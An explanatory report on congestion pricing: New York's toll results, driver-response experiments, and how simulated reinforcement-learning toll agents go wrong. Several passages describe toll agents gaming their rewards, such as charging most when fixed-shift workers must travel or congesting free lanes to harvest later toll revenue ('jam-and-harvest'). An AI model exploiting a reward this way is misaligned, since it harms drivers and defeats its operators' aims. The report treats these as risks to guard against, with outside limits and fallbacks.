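The average trip into the zone took 36 minutes before the charge, so a 3.7% increase in speed saves about 1.3 minutes. Nearly 270,000 passenger cars entered on an average weekday in the first two months. If each saved 1.3 minutes, the total saving would be about 5,800 hours a day. If drivers elsewhere in the region made ten million 20-minute trips a day, and speeds on those trips rose by 1%, each trip would be only 12 seconds shorter, but the total saving would be about 33,000 hours a day.

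Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* reports a measured total saving of 461,000 hours a week, most of it on trips entirely outside the zone, such as those from Brooklyn to Queens. An earlier abstract by Cook and colleagues valued the net gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any benefit from the revenue.

A reward based only on speeds inside the zone would therefore have a scope error, because it would leave out most of this benefit.

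### Who lost in New York

The drivers who pay are probably the largest group left worse off, at least before the city spends the revenue. If the trip home also used to take 36 minutes, the average driver saves about 1.3 minutes on the way in and 2.1 on the way out. Saving 3.4 minutes is worth $9 only to someone who values time at about $160 an hour or more. Some drivers save much more than the average, and others benefit from more predictable journeys, because the charge also made extreme delays less common.

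Speeds rose by similar amounts in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. In the first two months, however, average speeds on Bronx roads fell by 2.5%, although Bronx residents' trips into the zone became faster. A citywide average would hide a local loss like this. The August 2026 version finds little evidence that slowdowns anywhere offset the gains, so the early fall may not have lasted.

The charge also treats vehicles unequally. Taxis pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hailing cars $1.50, so a taxi has to make twelve trips to pay the $9 charged to a private car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, call this inequitable, and ineffective because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A learning agent that could change only the $9 charge would have the same problem, however well it was trained.

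Some of the benefits are not included in any of the rewards used in the toll simulations. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *New York's Congestion Toll Helped Ambulances Move Faster*, found that emergency medical crews reached patients sooner after the toll began. A reward based on total travel time would give a minute saved by an ambulance the same weight as a minute saved by any other vehicle.

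### Counting cars at a few locations

Speed data do not measure how many cars left the road. Cox (2026), in *The successes and failures of New York City's cordon pricing*, concludes that the evidence so far suggests fewer vehicles are entering the city's pricing zone. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, estimates that hourly traffic in the zone fell by 42% compared with Manhattan streets further north.

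That figure is too uncertain to rely on. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 44%. The comparison uses three locations inside the zone and three outside, and those inside average only five days of counts before the charge and three after it. When Prajapati repeated the calculation with a false start date a year earlier, when there was no charge, the estimated fall was 64%.

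The size of the effect also depends on the calculation. Average traffic fell by 15% at the three locations in the zone and rose by 4% at the other three, a relative fall of about 18%. Another calculation, which uses vehicle counts and adjusts for weather and time of day, gives a reduction of 107 vehicles an hour, or 7% of the earlier average. The 42% figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of traffic, in which a drop from 20 cars to 10 at night counts about as much as a drop from 2,000 to 1,000 in the rush hour.

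Prajapati also found 25% more traffic on a group of bridges and interpreted this as drivers switching routes. But the group includes the approaches to the Williamsburg Bridge, which lead into the zone, and the reported fall is based on three locations, two of which are on those same approaches. The 25% figure is a before-and-after change with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of diversion.

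### What drivers do instead

Unlike speed data, experiments that track individual drivers can show what the drivers who stayed away did instead. *Road Pricing under Heterogeneity* (Ater, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 10,000 Israeli drivers between November 2019 and November 2021. *Can Usage-Based Pricing Reduce Traffic Congestion?* (Vasserman, 2024) called it the largest experiment of its kind to date.

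*Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment's design. The researchers only monitored each driver for the first six months, then gave them a virtual budget and deducted a charge for each kilometre based on the time and place. Drivers received whatever was left in cash. Because people joined at different times, the researchers could compare drivers who faced charges with others who were still only being monitored. This comparison matters because the pandemic changed everyone's driving during the experiment.

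Drivers who faced charges drove less at congested times and places, partly by making fewer trips and partly by leaving at different times. Those with flexible schedules or good public transport were better able to adjust. In the Texas simulations, by contrast, drivers differ only in how much they will pay to save time. A nurse with a fixed shift and a consultant who can start at any hour might value an hour equally but respond very differently to a toll. An agent rewarded for revenue could learn to charge the most when people like the nurse have to travel.

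Whether such drivers gain or lose can depend on how the revenue is used. In the invented example below, a $6 toll applies before 9 a.m. One driver has to travel then and pays the toll. The other leaves later, which is slightly inconvenient but costs nothing.

| | Fixed shift | Flexible hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $4 | $0 |
| Inconvenience of leaving later | $0 | −$1 |
| Toll | −$6 | $0 |
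| Result if the authority keeps the revenue | −$2 | −$1 |
| Result with an equal refund of $3 each | +$1 | +$2 |

Both drivers are worse off until the toll revenue is returned to them, even though the time saved is worth more than the inconvenience. Ater and colleagues examined the same question with a model of the roads around Tel Aviv. According to Nordqvist, returning all the revenue produced a gain in economic welfare comparable to the gain from adding a lane to every highway in the area, ignoring construction costs. The revenue was also enough to compensate everyone who lost.

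These gains come from the model, and nobody has paid such compensation in practice. The participants were volunteers, and drivers spending from a budget they were given may respond differently from drivers who are billed. The model also leaves out some long-term changes in where people live and work.

In *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026) found a different response when they charged Swiss travellers for the costs their trips imposed on others, including congestion, pollution and accidents. Over eight weeks, these costs fell significantly, mainly because people switched from driving to other ways of travelling. The city simulations in which drivers can change only their route leave out this response.

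Road charges can reduce driving without doing much to reduce congestion. Martin and Thornton (2018), in *To Drive or Not to Drive*, tracked 1,400 vehicles for nine months. Under a uniform charge per kilometre, a 10% higher price reduced driving by only about 1.3%. Most of the reduction was in high-speed driving and at off-peak times, when the roads had spare capacity. Charges for peak hours or central areas did more to reduce driving in congested conditions. An agent rewarded for reducing kilometres driven might therefore score well by discouraging trips that add little to congestion.

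Shorter travel times can also overstate the benefit of road pricing. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2018) ran an experiment in Bangalore that tested charges for leaving at peak times and for driving through a small area. Commuters were moderately flexible about when they left. Simulations based on their choices suggested that the best charge would cut travel times noticeably but barely improve welfare, because the inconvenience of travelling at other times would nearly cancel the value of the time saved. An agent rewarded for low travel time would score well in such a city even though residents gained very little. Kreindler also found that travel time rose moderately and steadily with traffic, unlike the steep curves in New York, so removing a few cars may not have the same effect in every city.

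Some driver responses to road pricing take years. In *Road Pricing with Green Vehicle Exemptions*, Tebbe found that Stockholm commuters responded to the congestion charge by buying exempt vehicles and changing where they lived and worked. A toll agent trained on months of simulated commuting, with fixed homes and cars, could not learn to account for either change.

### When a higher toll attracts drivers

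In toll simulators, a higher toll normally makes fewer drivers choose the express lane. Research on express lanes, including those in Minnesota, has sometimes found that more drivers choose the lane when the toll rises. One explanation is that drivers approaching the entrance can't see the traffic ahead but know that the toll rises with congestion. They would then take a high toll as a sign that the free lanes are jammed and the express lane is worth paying for.

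The pattern can also appear when no driver responds this way. If the toll rises automatically as the lane fills, busy hours will have both high tolls and many paying drivers. For example, if the lane carries 600 cars an hour in a quiet period at $2 and 1,400 in the rush hour at $6, a line through these two points implies that each extra dollar attracts 200 cars, even if every driver would prefer to pay less. An agent trained on a simulator with this error would cut the rush-hour toll to reduce traffic in the lane, but the lower toll would draw more real drivers into it until it filled.

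The opposite error is as dangerous. Suppose that each extra dollar removes 100 cars an hour in the simulator but attracts 50 on the real road, because drivers treat the toll as a warning of congestion. The agent's target is 1,500 cars an hour in the express lane, and the maximum toll is $10.

| Toll | Cars expected by the simulator | Cars on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | – | 1,700 |
| $5 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
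| $8 | 1,500 | 1,950 |
| $10 (ceiling) | 1,750 | 2,050 |

Each toll increase makes the lane fuller, so the agent raises the toll again until it reaches the ceiling. On a real road the effect would fade at some price, because no likely time saving would be worth the toll. The feedback rule that Pandey and colleagues tested would have the same problem, since it also raises the toll when the lane has too many vehicles.

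An operator can find out whether a higher toll attracts or deters drivers by changing the toll slightly at random, regardless of traffic, and comparing how many drivers pay. But the result may not hold under a new policy. Drivers treat a high toll as a warning of congestion because the toll has followed congestion in the past. If an agent started charging high tolls before a jam formed, as the Texas revenue agents did, drivers would eventually stop trusting the signal. Signs showing travel times for both sets of lanes would reduce the problem, because drivers would not have to guess those times from the price.

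### How authorities set tolls in 2026

Most real congestion charges are much simpler than the simulated ones. Jalota and colleagues note that large schemes, including those in London and New York, mostly rely on fixed charges. New York's charge for cars will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, on a schedule that does not depend on daily traffic.

Tel Aviv's planned charge is similar. Globes' *Tender issued for operating Tel Aviv congestion charge* describes a law that divides the area into three rings and sets the price for each. In the morning, drivers heading towards the centre will pay 10 shekels each for the inner and middle rings and 5 for the outer one. The afternoon charges are half as high and apply in both directions. A commuter who crosses all three rings in the morning and again in the afternoon would pay 37.5 shekels, which The Jerusalem Post reports is also the daily cap. An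 agent could not change these prices unless legislators changed the law.

The state expects the Tel Aviv charge to raise 1.4 billion shekels a year. Half will go to expanding public transport and the rest will help pay for a metro. This could help drivers who have no good alternative, but only after the new services open, whereas the refunds modelled by Ater and colleagues would offset the charge directly.

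Express lanes with tolls that vary with traffic are the main exception. On the I-405 express lanes in Washington State, the lowest-income quarter of drivers gained the most compared with a road where every lane was free. They had the longest commutes and paid low tolls for the time they saved.

Singapore is the most likely place for citywide real-time road pricing. Jalota and colleagues say its new system, ERP 2.0, is meant to allow real-time pricing on individual roads throughout the network. The system could apply the tolls that Chen and colleagues imagined for the city, but it does not determine who or what chooses them. None of the toll agents in the earlier studies set prices on a real road.

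### What a cautious trial would need

A road authority could begin by running the policy without acting on it. The agent would receive live sensor readings and record the toll it would have charged, while the existing system continued to set the price. This would reveal faulty readings, sudden jumps and tolls that make no sense to the staff. It would also show whether the simulator predicts traffic correctly at the tolls drivers pay. But if the agent recommends $7 while drivers pay $4, the authority learns nothing about how they would respond to $7.

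The authority could learn how drivers respond to price changes by making small random changes to the existing toll, such as 25 cents up or down on different days. It should do this before the agent controls any prices, so that it can correct the driver-choice model, including the direction of the response. Where it has the data, it should also analyse drivers with fixed working hours or poor public transport separately, because an average response can hide people who have no choice but to pay.

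When the agent starts to set prices, a program outside the policy should enforce the limits. Besides a floor and ceiling, the authority should limit how much the toll can change at once and how far it can move from the existing schedule, perhaps to within $1 in the first months. On an express lane, it also needs to limit delay in the free lanes to prevent jam-and-harvest, in which the agent congests those lanes early to collect more toll revenue later.

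The authority has to measure traffic beyond the priced road and start well before the trial. Suppose traffic on a parallel street typically varies by 5% from day to day. To distinguish a 1% change from chance, the authority would need about 200 days of counts before the trial and 200 during it. Combining 50 such streets would cut this to about four days before and four during if their traffic varied independently, but weather and holidays affect all of them at once, so the authority also needs comparison roads too far away for the toll to affect. It should report results for each area, since an average across the city could hide a slowdown like the early one in the Bronx.

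The trial also has to last long enough for drivers to adapt. Switching tolls every week, as Zou and colleagues did with signals, would be a poor test because commuters may not change their habits for a price that lasts only a week. In New York, the gain in speed took more than four months to stabilize.

Finally, the authority needs a fallback rule and clear conditions for switching to it. These could include failed sensors, a toll that stays at the ceiling for half an hour, excessive delay on a nearby street, or a lane that keeps filling up as the toll rises. The existing toll timetable is a safer fallback than a feedback rule, which would keep raising the toll as the lane filled. The switch should be gradual, because a sudden drop from $9 to $3 could draw many drivers into a lane that is already full.
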